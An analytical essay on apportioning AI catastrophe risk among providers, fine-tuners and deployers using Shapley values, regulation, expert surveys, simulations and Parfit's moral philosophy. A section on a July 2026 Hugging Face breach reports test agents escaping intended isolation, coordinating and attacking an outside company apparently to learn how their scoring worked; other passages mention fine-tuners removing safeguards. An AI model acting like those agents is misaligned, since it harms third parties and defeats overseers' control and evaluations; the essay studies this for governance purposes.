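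Not all of the EU AI Act's duties for these actors apply yet. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Most of the Act's requirements for AI systems cover only those it classes as high-risk, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these requirements will apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, the Act puts more pressure on the provider than on the deployer. This matches the order of their Shapley shares only by coincidence.

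### Assigning tasks by information and control

Another approach is to give each task to whoever has enough knowledge and control to carry it out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains why no company in the chain has enough of both for the whole system. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. The firms that use the resulting systems understand that use best, but may not know about failures that companies earlier in the chain found.

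The paper gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk its suppliers created. Suppliers may keep what they know secret for commercial reasons, or they may not know about the risk themselves. The risk may also come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. The 6 points in the supply-chain case that exist only when all three companies take part correspond to this last kind of risk, which better disclosure alone would not reveal in advance.

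The paper would keep primary responsibility with the firm that uses the AI while bringing its suppliers within reach of regulators. Microsoft, a large supplier, funded the research and would presumably welcome leaving primary responsibility with the user more than it would welcome regulation of suppliers.

The EU's rules already assign some responsibilities according to who has information and control. A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to tell the companies that build on it what the model is for, how to integrate it and what kind of data it was trained on. When a customer fine-tunes a model, the European Commission considers who controls the weights in deciding whether the customer or the original provider made the modification. This distinction is useful for safeguard removal because a provider that offers fine-tuning through its API can inspect the training data and refuse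 the job, whereas one that has published its weights can do neither.

Asking who has control also gives answers in the other cases where intuition shifted although the group risks stayed the same. The deployer decides what goes into and out of its product, so filtering is its task, even if the provider's and fine-tuner's shares of the risk would not suggest it. A provider that foresees misuse of an open model will lose control of it on release, so its tasks are to test the model beforehand and decide whether to publish it.

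The weakness of this approach is that a company can avoid tasks by giving up control. A provider that publishes its weights can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, so a rule based only on current control would require less of it than of a careful competitor that kept its model behind an API. Regulators would have to hold the provider responsible for the decision to give up control.

Tasks are easier to assign within a single company. Providers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and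 computing power. A company's management can enforce this arrangement because it controls everyone involved, but nobody has that control over a separate provider, fine-tuner and deployer.

*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that disclosure-based rules can make up for this. It argues that the Act assumes clear boundaries between roles and fairly stable risks, and that AI agents fit neither assumption because they act with little supervision and adapt as they go. Agents also widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

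### The experts' ratings

The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts who is responsible for addressing AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own fields, they rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

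The panel held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible, with median ratings of 4 to 5 for most risks. People affected by AI without using it had medians of 2 to 3. The study describes deployers and infrastructure providers as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. It has no category for fine-tuners, who fall between developers of specialised AI and deployers.

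The study argues for concentrating on general-purpose developers because one model can contribute to many kinds of harm, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once, while deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst outcomes. The Shapley value partly supports this. Suppose one base model feeds 20 supply chains like the one above, each with its own fine-tuner and deployer, and their harms simply add up. In units of average harm, the total is 221, and the shares are 91 for the provider, 4 for each fine-tuner and 2.5 for each deployer. The provider bears less than half of the total, but more than 20 times as much as any other company.

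Not every expert agreed. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that we don't usually hold a knife's maker more responsible than the person who commits a crime with it. The study attributes disagreement about responsibility mainly to people's values, including how they weigh direct and distant causes, so more data probably wouldn't settle it.

Turning these ratings into shares would be a mistake because the lowest possible rating is 1, not zero. Suppose experts rated the provider 5, the fine-tuner 4 and the deployer 3. Dividing 12 points in proportion to these ratings gives 5, 4 and 3, which looks close to the Shapley value. But if the analyst added a fourth company that everybody rated "not at all responsible", it would receive 0.9 of the 12 points.

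A regulator that makes AI safer has a negative with-and-without share, yet the experts rated governments among the most responsible actors. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and the experts gave one rating covering all three. An actor could therefore score highly because it caused the danger or because only it could stop it.

### Duties compared with shares

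Assigning duties has the practical advantage that nobody has to estimate the risk from hypothetical combinations of companies. A fine-tuner can calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts work, and a regulator can check whether a provider wrote the required documents.

A regulator can also impose overlapping duties, requiring the provider to harden its safeguards, the fine-tuner to preserve them and the deployer to install a filter, even though one of these might be enough. Each company must then do its whole task whatever the others do. This is useful when any single safeguard might fail. If the companies instead divide a fixed total of responsibility, a larger share for one means a smaller share for another, which gives them a reason to spend money arguing about the division.

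Overlap also has a drawback. The Delphi study warns that when responsibility is spread over many actors, nobody may end up holding it, and each company may assume that the others have dealt with the danger. Shares that add up to the whole risk avoid this because they leave none of it unassigned.

Duties also don't let a regulator derive each company's target from a limit on total risk. With Shapley shares, a regulator that wanted to halve the 12 percent risk could halve each share, setting targets of 2.75 percentage points for the provider, 2 for the fine-tuner and 1.25 for the deployer. These might not be the cheapest targets, but together they would meet the limit. All three companies could comply with the EU's rules and still leave the risk well above 6 percent, particularly if the fine-tuner removed safeguards while staying below the one-third threshold.

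A better test for this fine-tuner would be based on the modified model's behaviour, such as whether it still refuses dangerous requests, rather than on the computing power used to modify it. The Commission calls its threshold the most suitable approach for now and says it may revise it as technology and the market evolve. But thousands of small modifiers would then have to test their models, and many would find that much harder than adding up their computing power.

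## Estimating shares from risk models, simulations and incidents

Every figure used so far for the group risk of AI companies has been invented. Since late 2025, researchers have begun to calculate shares from expert estimates, simulations of interacting agents and logs of what AI systems did. None of this work divides a catastrophic risk among companies, but it shows what doing so would require. Researchers can now apply these methods to a real event, an attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026.

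### Expert estimates of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI raises the yearly cost of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack.

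Each model has three versions. The first covers attackers who get no real help from AI, and the second covers attackers with unrestricted use of the best AI available in autumn 2025. The third assumes an AI that can solve even the hardest tasks chosen from two cybersecurity tests.

Because the four factors multiply, Murray and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the logarithm of the risk. Suppose AI brings in 1.5 times as many attackers, who each launch 1.2 times as many attacks, which succeed twice as often and do 1.25 times the damage. The risk is then 4.5 times as high. The logarithms of the four multipliers are 0.405, 0.182, 0.693 and 0.223, and they add up to 1.504, the logarithm of 4.5. A factor adds the same amount to the logarithm whichever factors have already changed, so its Shapley value is the logarithm of its multiplier. Dividing each value by 1.504 gives shares of 27, 12,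 46 and 15 percent.

This is convenient because the with-and-without shares are the same, so nobody has to calculate the risk for every combination of factors. The drawback is that the percentages are shares of the logarithm rather than of the money. If the number of attackers doubles and the success rate rises tenfold, the extra attackers get 23 percent of the increase in the logarithm but 29 percent of the increase in dollars.

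The shortcut also requires every factor to be above zero without AI. It would fail in the supply-chain case because removing the base-model provider reduces the risk to zero, which has no logarithm.

The factor that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attacks per attacker. When Murray and colleagues divided the change in the success rate among the steps of an attack, they highlighted getting into a network, running code there and doing the final damage in their summary. In their detailed results, moving between machines and gaining higher access rights also stand out. Even these steps vary in their effect, and getting into the network has a negative share in some scenarios.

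Negative shares need careful reading. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, current AI lowers the risk in the models. This is partly because clumsy AI tools might slow down skilled attackers, and partly because of how the risk was estimated. The estimated ranges for attackers with AI were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attackers without it, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues also scale the shares so that their absolute values total 100 percent. Shares of 60, 25 and −15 percent, for example, meet this rule but add up to 70 percent.

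Human experts produced the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five kinds of expert. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

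An error of that size can change which factor has the larger share. If the human experts think AI will quadruple the number of attackers and double their success rate, the extra attackers account for 67 percent of the increase. If the language model's estimate of the success rate is the same but its estimate of the number of attackers is 70 percent lower, that number rises to only 1.2 times its original level, and the extra attackers account for 21 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

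### From attack factors to companies

These shares belong to factors and steps, not to AI companies. The same risk models would also give the risk from any group of developers if attackers were assumed to always use the most capable AI available. Murray and colleagues tie each factor to the hardest test task that the attackers' AI can solve, so the risk depends on how capable that AI is. Under this assumption, the risk from a group is the risk from the member with the most capable AI.

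Suppose developers D, E and F have models that would add 10, 16 and 20 units of average yearly harm if each were the only one available. All three together add 20. The with-and-without shares are 0, 0 and 4, since only F's departure would weaken the attackers. The Shapley value splits the first 10 units equally among all three developers, since any of their models could add that much. It splits the next 6 between E and F and assigns the last 4 to F. The Shapley shares are 3.3 for D, 6.3 for E and 10.3 for F.

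This calculation leaves out safeguards, as do the models by Murray and colleagues, who assume that attackers can get round any protection. They suggest that later versions multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access. Leaving out safeguards is reasonable when estimating how much AI adds to cybercrime, but it is a serious omission when dividing the risk among companies, because two companies with equally capable models may differ mainly in how well they protect those models.

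If F's safeguards kept out every attacker, the total would fall to 16 units, and the shares would be 5 for D, 11 for E and 0 for F. D and E would bear more without having changed anything, because attackers could no longer use F's model as a substitute for theirs. A regulator that charged by Shapley share would have to explain to D why its charge rose by half when a competitor became safer.

Murray and colleagues also leave out how defenders would respond, including by using AI. A model that helps defenders more than attackers would reduce risk, but their estimates could not show this.

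### Running a simulation again

Experts have little experience of large numbers of AI agents dealing with one another, but researchers can simulate the agents and then rerun the simulation with some of them behaving differently. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models as the agents in three small simulations. In an economy, 10 agents decide whether to work and consume; in a stock market, 10 agents trade an index; and in a social network, 20 agents like or dislike posts. Each run continues until a measure of instability, such as the variance of errors in forecasting inflation, passes a danger threshold. The paper then divides up the final value of that measure.

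They treat each action as a separate player, so a typical run of the simulated economy, with 10 agents and about 34 time steps, has about 340 players. To find the group risk of a set of actions, they replay those actions exactly, replace all the others with actions that experts have marked as safe, and let the simulated world develop from there. They estimate each action's Shapley value from 1,000 random samples and add up the results by agent, by time step and by type of behaviour.

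Replacing an action with a safe one is similar to the earlier suggestion of treating an absent company as one that takes reasonable care, and it likewise requires someone to define what is safe. Tang and colleagues write that the shares sum to the whole final risk, but this is true only if a run of only safe actions has no risk. Otherwise, the shares sum to the difference in risk between the actual run and the all-safe run.

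Replaying actions also holds the agents' behaviour fixed. An agent that sold stock during a crash sells it again in the replay, even if the crash no longer happens.

In the simulated economy, most of the risk had built up by about a fifth to just over half of the way through the run, depending on the language model. In the market and the social network, it usually appeared shortly before the threshold. A regulator would therefore have had time to intervene in the economy, but very little in the other two simulations.

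Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is zero when every agent has an equal share. It averages between about 0.4 and 0.6 for the economy and the market. With ten agents, a coefficient of 0.5 would result if five had equal shares and the other five had none, and half of the agents is not a small subset.

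The agents' shares have another problem, because adding up the shares of an agent's actions is not the same as treating the agent as one player. Counting X's two equivalent models separately raised X's combined share, and here each agent is counted as 20 to 34 players. Grouping each agent's actions into a bloc, as the Owen value does, would avoid this.

Tang and colleagues tested their sampling against exact Shapley values in a version with 4 agents and 5 time steps, which has 20 actions and just over a million groups of actions. The two sets of shares had nearly the same proportions, with a similarity score typically above 0.99 out of 1. The full runs have roughly 270 to 410 actions, too many to check this way. Their individual shares are also smaller, so the same sampling error would distort them more.

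Their second test replaces the 3 or 10 actions with the largest shares and measures how far the final risk falls. They compared the Shapley value with four other ways of picking out dangerous actions, across three worlds and five language models, replacing 3 actions and then 10 in each case. The Shapley value gave the largest fall in 24 of the 30 comparisons. In the other six, a method called AgenTracer did better, sometimes by a wide margin. In the stock market world with the Llama model, replacing the top 3 actions picked by AgenTracer cut the risk by 45 percent, while replacing the top 3 picked by the Shapley value cut it by 17 percent.

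Two details weaken this result. In the economy with the Qwen model, replacing the 3 actions with the highest Shapley values raised the risk by 32 percent, although replacing the actions chosen by the other methods raised it more. In the stock market, the top-3 figures for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, which looks like a copying error. The test also measures the with-and-without share of the actions replaced together, which even exact Shapley values don't always predict.

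### A formula instead of a rerun

Sampling 1,000 orders of 340 actions takes up to 340,000 evaluations of group risk for a single run. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, a May 2026 paper from some of the same institutions as Tang and colleagues' work, avoids this computation with the Aumann-Shapley allocation.

The paper describes each agent by a few numbers and writes the collective outcome as a formula in those numbers. To calculate the agents' shares, it increases all the numbers together from zero. For a million agents, the calculation took about 9 milliseconds on one computer, compared with about 15 minutes for Shapley values estimated from 1,000 sampled orderings of the agents.

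The agents in the main test are 1,671,587 active accounts on the social network Bluesky, not AI systems. The researchers followed them for 14 days in April 2026 after filtering out likely bots. Most results use a formula that measures how much attention a topic gets by combining the average account's followers, posts on the topic and replies received, each on a logarithmic scale. Under this formula, an account's share is the average of its shares of all followers, posts and replies. For example, an account with 2 percent of the followers, none of the posts and 1 percent of the replies gets a 1 percent share.

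This simplicity makes the calculation fast, because nobody has to work out what would have happened to the topic without a particular account. The researchers make clear that a large share does not imply that the account caused the outcome. For a catastrophe, the difficult part would be writing a formula that gives the risk for any combination of agents, which somebody would have to do first.

The accuracy checks test the method's arithmetic, but not whether the formula describes the world correctly. On artificial formulas with known answers, the method was correct to within tiny numerical errors. The paper also reports that, in three simulations of language-model agents, the method ranks agents in the same order as sampled Shapley values wherever sampling is computationally feasible.

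The choice of baseline matters much more. Measuring growth from zero or from the average account gave the same ranking of 10,000 accounts. Measuring it from each account's figures on the first day gave an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The two rankings shared nearly all of their top ten accounts but only about half of their top hundred. The first day is a natural baseline for finding out who was behind a change during those two weeks, so this disagreement deserves more attention than the paper gives it.

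The paper's main finding is that an incomplete list of actors can distort their estimated shares. Among all accounts, the tenth with the most followers had 24 percent of the attention to one topic, but accounts from that tenth had 48 percent in samples of 100 accounts drawn from the most visible 5 percent. The paper proves that a single correction factor always repairs such a distortion if the outcome is an average over agents, but that this guarantee fails for other kinds of outcome. An analyst who divided AI risk among only the best-known companies could make a similar mistake, and a single factor might not correct it, because the probability of at least one catastrophe is not an average over companies.

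### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

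If the actors are the companies that built and ran the agents, OpenAI's share is 100 percent, because all the agents were its own. If the actors are the agents, the methods give answers of little use. Removing any one of the 700 attackers would probably have changed nothing, so each would have a with-and-without share of zero. If the 700 were alike and no other actor contributed, each would have a Shapley share of about 0.14 percent.

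A more useful list would contain things that OpenAI could have changed:

- the channel through which the agents communicated
- the 700 or so agents that joined
- the 500 or so that exchanged messages but did not join
- the design of the evaluation, since METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked

Four items form 15 groups. For each group, an analyst would need the chance of a break-in when the missing items take a safe form, such as agents with no way to communicate or a scoring system the agents already understand. METR's counts identify the agents in the second and third items, but they cover only the case where all four items were present. Even in that case, a single break-in does not give the probability, because it could have happened whether the chance was 5 percent or 95 percent.

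The missing figures matter a great deal. Suppose the attack needed both the channel and some minimum number of the 700 agents, and that the other two items made no difference.

| Agents needed, out of 700 | Channel's Shapley share | All 700 agents' Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 350 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 700 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In all four rows, removing the channel would remove the whole risk, so its with-and-without share is 100%. METR counted the agents that joined, not the number the attack needed, so its count is consistent with every row.

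OpenAI could narrow this down by repeating the evaluation against a mock target with different items removed. It would take about 100 runs to estimate one group's probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, so 15 groups would need about 1,500 runs, each with up to 1,200 agents. Outsiders could not do this without access to the same models. Testing the agents one at a time would take less compute, but it could miss harm that arises only when they act together.

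### Records of who did what

Better records would reduce the guesswork. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that AI agents keep provenance, a running record of which component did what and which company was behind it. They would then record responsibility in a three-way table organized by party, harmful event, and dimension, such as law, regulation, professional standards or ethics. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1. A party's overall share for an event is the weighted average of its entries, and people choose the weights for each setting where the agents work.

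Under their rules, a party's share is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in the same role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining share goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring.

Hu and colleagues define a party's contribution as the probability of the harm minus what that probability would have been without the party's decisions. This is the with-and-without share, so it has the same weakness. The interchangeable developers, X and Y, would each have a contribution of zero, and all of the risk would be attributed to institutions.

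The rules also don't determine the institutions' share. In the supply-chain case, the three companies' contributions are in the ratio 12 to 10 to 7. The rules would allow the companies shares of 41, 34 and 24 percent, leaving almost nothing for institutions. They would also allow each company half of that share, with institutions receiving half of the total. Using Shapley values instead of these contributions would determine the institutions' share. If the provider could not have foreseen the harm, its Shapley value, 5.5 of the 12 points, would go to institutions, and the other two companies would keep theirs.

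To show that such records could be useful, Hu and colleagues trained monitors that read the steps an agent has taken so far and estimate whether its task will fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four standard tests. In one example, an agent browsing the web made a poorly targeted search about a quarter of the way through its task, when the estimated probability of failure was 51 percent. Hu and colleagues trace this to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not limited what the agent could look up.

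The monitor produced the 51 percent figure, but Hu and colleagues linked it to the developer by their own judgement. A prediction that a run will fail is also different from an estimate of how much safer the run would have been without that developer. Even within one system, behaviour alone may not identify a unique division, so *CENTRY* treats its division among data, hardware and models as a working convention.

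### A shared cause of failure

Hundreds of the 1,200 agents went wrong together, as one would expect of similar systems that can communicate. Developers that use similar methods may also fail together, which would change their shares even if each company's own risk were known exactly.

Suppose we change the independent case so that part of each developer's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all three use. If the flaw causes trouble, every active developer causes a catastrophe. The stand-alone risks remain 30 percent for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, so the risk from each developer's separate causes is smaller than before.

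With a 5 percent chance of the shared failure, A's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is still 0.7, which is now 0.95 × 0.737. Dividing B's and C's chances by 0.95 gives 0.842 and 0.947. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.737 × 0.842 × 0.947, or 44.2 percent. Without C it would be 41.1 percent, so C's with-and-without share is 3.1 points.

| Chance of shared failure | Total risk | With-and-without shares (A; B; C) | Sum | Shapley shares (A; B; C) |
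|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.6; 12.6; 5.6 | 39.8 | 25.7; 16.2; 7.7 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 19.9; 10.5; 3.1 | 33.5 | 24.1; 14.4; 5.7 |
| 10% | 37.8 | 17.8; 7.8; 0 | 25.6 | 22.2; 12.2; 3.3 |

The share of the smallest developer, C, is the most sensitive to shared failure. A shared failure risk of 5 percent cuts C's with-and-without share by almost half but A's by only 8 percent. At 10 percent, all of C's risk comes from the shared cause, so removing C doesn't change the total risk as long as A or B remains. C's Shapley value is still 3.3 points, a third of the shared 10, because the three developers are equally responsible for that part.

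Unlike the overlap between independent risks, this effect remains when the risks are small. Suppose the stand-alone risks are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 percent, and each includes the same 0.005 percent from a shared cause. The total is very close to 0.05 percent. The with-and-without shares are 0.025, 0.015 and 0.005 percent, so the shared 0.005 percent is assigned to no one. C's share is half of its stand-alone risk.

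An analyst who measures only the developers' separate risks and misses the shared cause will instead underestimate the total. Adding a 5 percent shared failure to separate risks of 30, 20 and 10 percent raises the total from 49.6 to 52.1 percent but lowers each developer's with-and-without share by a twentieth. A company that reported only its own with-and-without share would look slightly safer because of a flaw it had helped to spread.

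### Errors in the estimates

Even without a shared cause, small shares are hard to measure, because a with-and-without share is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose an analyst estimates each group risk in the independent case with a typical error of 3 points, and the errors are unrelated. C's with-and-without share of 5.6 points then has a typical error of 4.2, so the analyst could hardly distinguish C from a harmless company. A's share of 21.6 points has the same typical error but clearly differs from zero.

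The Shapley value is less sensitive to errors in the group risks because it averages several differences. With the same errors, C's share of 7.7 points has a typical error of 2 points. This advantage depends on the errors being unrelated, and errors in estimates from one risk model seldom are. If the model overestimates every group risk by 10 percent, both methods overestimate every share by 10 percent, and the ratios between shares remain correct. The Shapley value also uses the risks of small hypothetical groups, such as C operating alone, which are further from anything analysts can observe.

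### Rivals' risks and low reports

Each developer knows much more about its own models than about its competitors'. In the independent case, A's with-and-without share shrinks as the risk from the others grows. If B and C together create a risk of 10 percent, A's share is 27 percentage points, and if they create 50 percent, it is 15. A company that calculates its own share can therefore reduce it by assuming that its rivals' risk is high, without misstating anything about itself.

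Murray and colleagues faced a milder form of the same problem with cybercrime. Attackers rarely reveal failed attempts, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations, so published sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

Understating its own risk helps a company even more. If A reports a 15 percent chance instead of 30 and the regulator believes it, the measured total falls from 49.6 to 38.8 percent.

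| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share, honest report | 25.7 | 16.2 | 7.7 |
| Shapley share, A reports half | 12.9 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| Part of a fixed fund, honest report | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Part of a fixed fund, A reports half | 33% | 45% | 22% |

If a regulator charges for each point of risk, A saves half of its bill and B and C pay slightly more. If the companies have to fill a fund of fixed size, B and C cover all of A's saving. This gives them a reason to challenge A's figure, which is useful, but they know less about A's models than A does and also have a reason to exaggerate A's risk. No division rule removes this conflict, because each company's report changes every company's share.

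A regulator can weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by using a high estimate until a company provides evidence for a lower one. Companies with good evidence then have a reason to disclose it. Hu and colleagues apply a similar idea to foresight. They judge a party by what it should reasonably have known, so it can't escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping safety assessments.

High default figures would burden small fine-tuners and deployers most, since they may have no way to measure their risk. A company whose true risk is above the default would also have no reason to disclose it. Independent evaluators with access to the models could check the stand-alone risks. The risks of combinations would be harder to check because an evaluator would need access to several companies' systems at once, and the companies might refuse to let competitors' products run alongside their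 own.

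## Shares of risk, blame and legal liability

Philosophers have objected to inferring an actor's share of responsibility from its share of risk, and courts often decline to make that inference. In the supply-chain case, the provider's Shapley share is 5.5 of the 12 points. The inference would make the provider responsible for 46 percent of a catastrophe and liable for 46 percent of the damages. The objection would remain even if independent evaluators had measured every group risk and the companies accepted the results.

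### The share-of-the-total view

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the step a name, the share-of-the-total view. It has four premises:

1. A group of people together produce a harm or a benefit.
2. Each member answers for a part of it.
3. The parts sum to the whole.
4. What each member should do depends on the size of their part.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tests the share-of-the-total view on a rescue. Floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and a lift will bring them all up if four people stand on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is 20 lives. Because 20 is more than 10, the view implies that the fifth person should join the others. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so ten people die who could have been saved.

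The view can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose the rescue needs all four people available, and one of them could instead save fifty lives elsewhere. That person's share of the rescue is 25 lives, so the view favours leaving, which saves fifty people but lets a hundred miners die.

Parfit tries to repair the view before rejecting it. He first subtracts whatever a person's joining takes from the others' shares. The fifth rescuer gains a share of 20 but lowers four other shares from 25 to 20, so the corrected figure is zero. He then adds whatever joining contributes to the others' shares. When all four rescuers are necessary, each has a share of 25 and makes possible the others' combined 75, for a total of 100.

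The corrected figures, 0 and 100, are the with-and-without shares. Each of the four necessary rescuers now counts as saving a hundred lives, so their shares add up to 400 although the rescue saved 100. Parfit doesn't object to this total, since each rescuer saves the hundred with the help of the others. He has given up the third premise to get the right answer about what to do.

Shapley values fail the same test. Five people who can replace one another get a share of 20 lives each, and four necessary people get 25 each, so comparing Shapley shares leads to both mistakes. Comparing shares can also mislead in the case of AI risk. Suppose Y, one of the two interchangeable developers, can either withdraw its model or remove an unrelated danger of 3 points, but not both. Removing the unrelated danger is better, because withdrawing reduces no risk while X's model stays on the market. Shapley values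 favor withdrawing, because Y's share of the interchangeable risk is 5 points.

The dispute has continued since Parfit's death. In *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers Parfit's arguments decisive and complains that the philosopher Leif Wenar still divides the lives saved among the people who jointly saved them.

### Harms that no single act changes

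Comparing outcomes with and without each actor, instead of assigning shares, brings back the problem of redundancy. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so on this comparison neither harmed him. Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

His solution is that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Each shooter acts wrongly because together they killed the man, and nobody has to work out whether each is responsible for half a death. Petersson observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about harms like this one, where there were more acts than were needed to cause the harm.

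Parfit defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire. The man would have lived if both shooters and Astaire had acted differently, but he would also have lived if only the shooters had.

For X and Y, the smallest group that could have prevented the harm is the pair, so both developers are to blame under Parfit's test, though neither is under the with-and-without share. The test does worse with the provider and its nine interchangeable fine-tuners. The provider could have prevented the whole 12 points alone, so it is the smallest group, and the nine fine-tuners belong to no harmful group even though each stripped out safeguards. Parfit admits a related gap, which is that there are several smallest groups when five people stand on a platform that needs four.

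Two of Parfit's other cases bear on the excuse that a rival's model would have done the same damage. In one, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit holds that both act wrongly. In the other, Y kills the man only because he is already dying of the poison and killing him is the only way to save somebody else. Parfit thinks this Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer.

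The two cases differ in how Y would have behaved without X. In the case where Y does wrong, Y would have killed the man anyway, so the man would have survived only if both X and Y had acted differently. In the case where Y does right, Y would have left the man alone.

An AI developer that points to its rivals' dangerous models is in the better position only if it would have held back had they held back, and only if its own release does enough good to justify it. These conditions are demanding, and outsiders can rarely check them. Being willing to hold back if rivals do can also increase a developer's share of the risk. If X and Y would each hold back if the other did, then either could have prevented all 10 points, and each has a with-and-without share of 10 instead of zero.

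Parfit also warns against ignoring effects because they are small. He imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony, and Parfit judges each torturer as harshly as one who tortured a single victim. Similarly, ten AI companies that each add 0.4 points to a risk can't excuse themselves because their additions are small. Parfit makes a similar point about small probabilities. If every component in every nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, and engineers ignore chances of that size, there will fairly soon be a catastrophe.

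### Shapley shares as a guide to action

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and time, has a similar dispute over how to divide credit. Donors want to know how much good their gifts did, but most projects have several donors.

In his 2019 essay *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere argues that with-and-without comparisons can lead well-meaning people to a worse result. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, and two smaller projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the large project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project needs both gifts. Either could claim only 10 units for a small project, so both choose the large one and produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Their Shapley shares of the large project are only 7.5 units each,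 less than the 10 each would get for a small project, so comparing Shapley shares leads them to fund the two small projects and produce 20 units.

But the example works only if neither Alice nor Bob has decided yet. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back, Alice can add 15 units by funding the large project or 10 by funding the small one. If she still compares 7.5 with 10, she picks the small project and the world loses 5 units. A defender of Shapley values can reasonably answer that Bob is no longer a player once his money is committed, so his gift belongs to the baseline. But Alice is then the only player, so her Shapley share equals her with-and-without share.

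*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value with an example of three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed, so their with-and-without shares sum to 37.5 percent, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5 percent. Funders who used these shares could reject all three teams.

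A commenter answered with a counterexample. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team trying to develop it costs 2. One team has an expected benefit of 4, so the net gain is 2 with one team. It is also 2 with two teams, and 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley share of a third of a unit. Because that share is positive, all three go ahead, although the third adds 1 unit of expected benefit at a cost of 2. The essay's author eventually agreed in the discussion that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for choosing what to fund.

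In all these examples, the actors can choose using the table of group results alone. Alice and Bob could see that 20 is more than 15, and the three teams could see that 2 is more than 1. Actors who can agree on a plan should pick the one with the best total, which they can do without dividing it. Actors who can't influence one another should each look at the difference their own act makes. Shapley shares could still help with later questions, such as which organisations have a good record.

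Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a different difficulty, which occurs when benefits arrive in lumps. A farmer can't move a heavy rock alone, but she and her wife can move it together. The first person to push achieves nothing until the second joins her, so judging by what the last person added would badly mislead anyone deciding how many people to hire. Côté and Steuwer regard the Shapley value, which gives each woman half the credit, as the right measure in principle.

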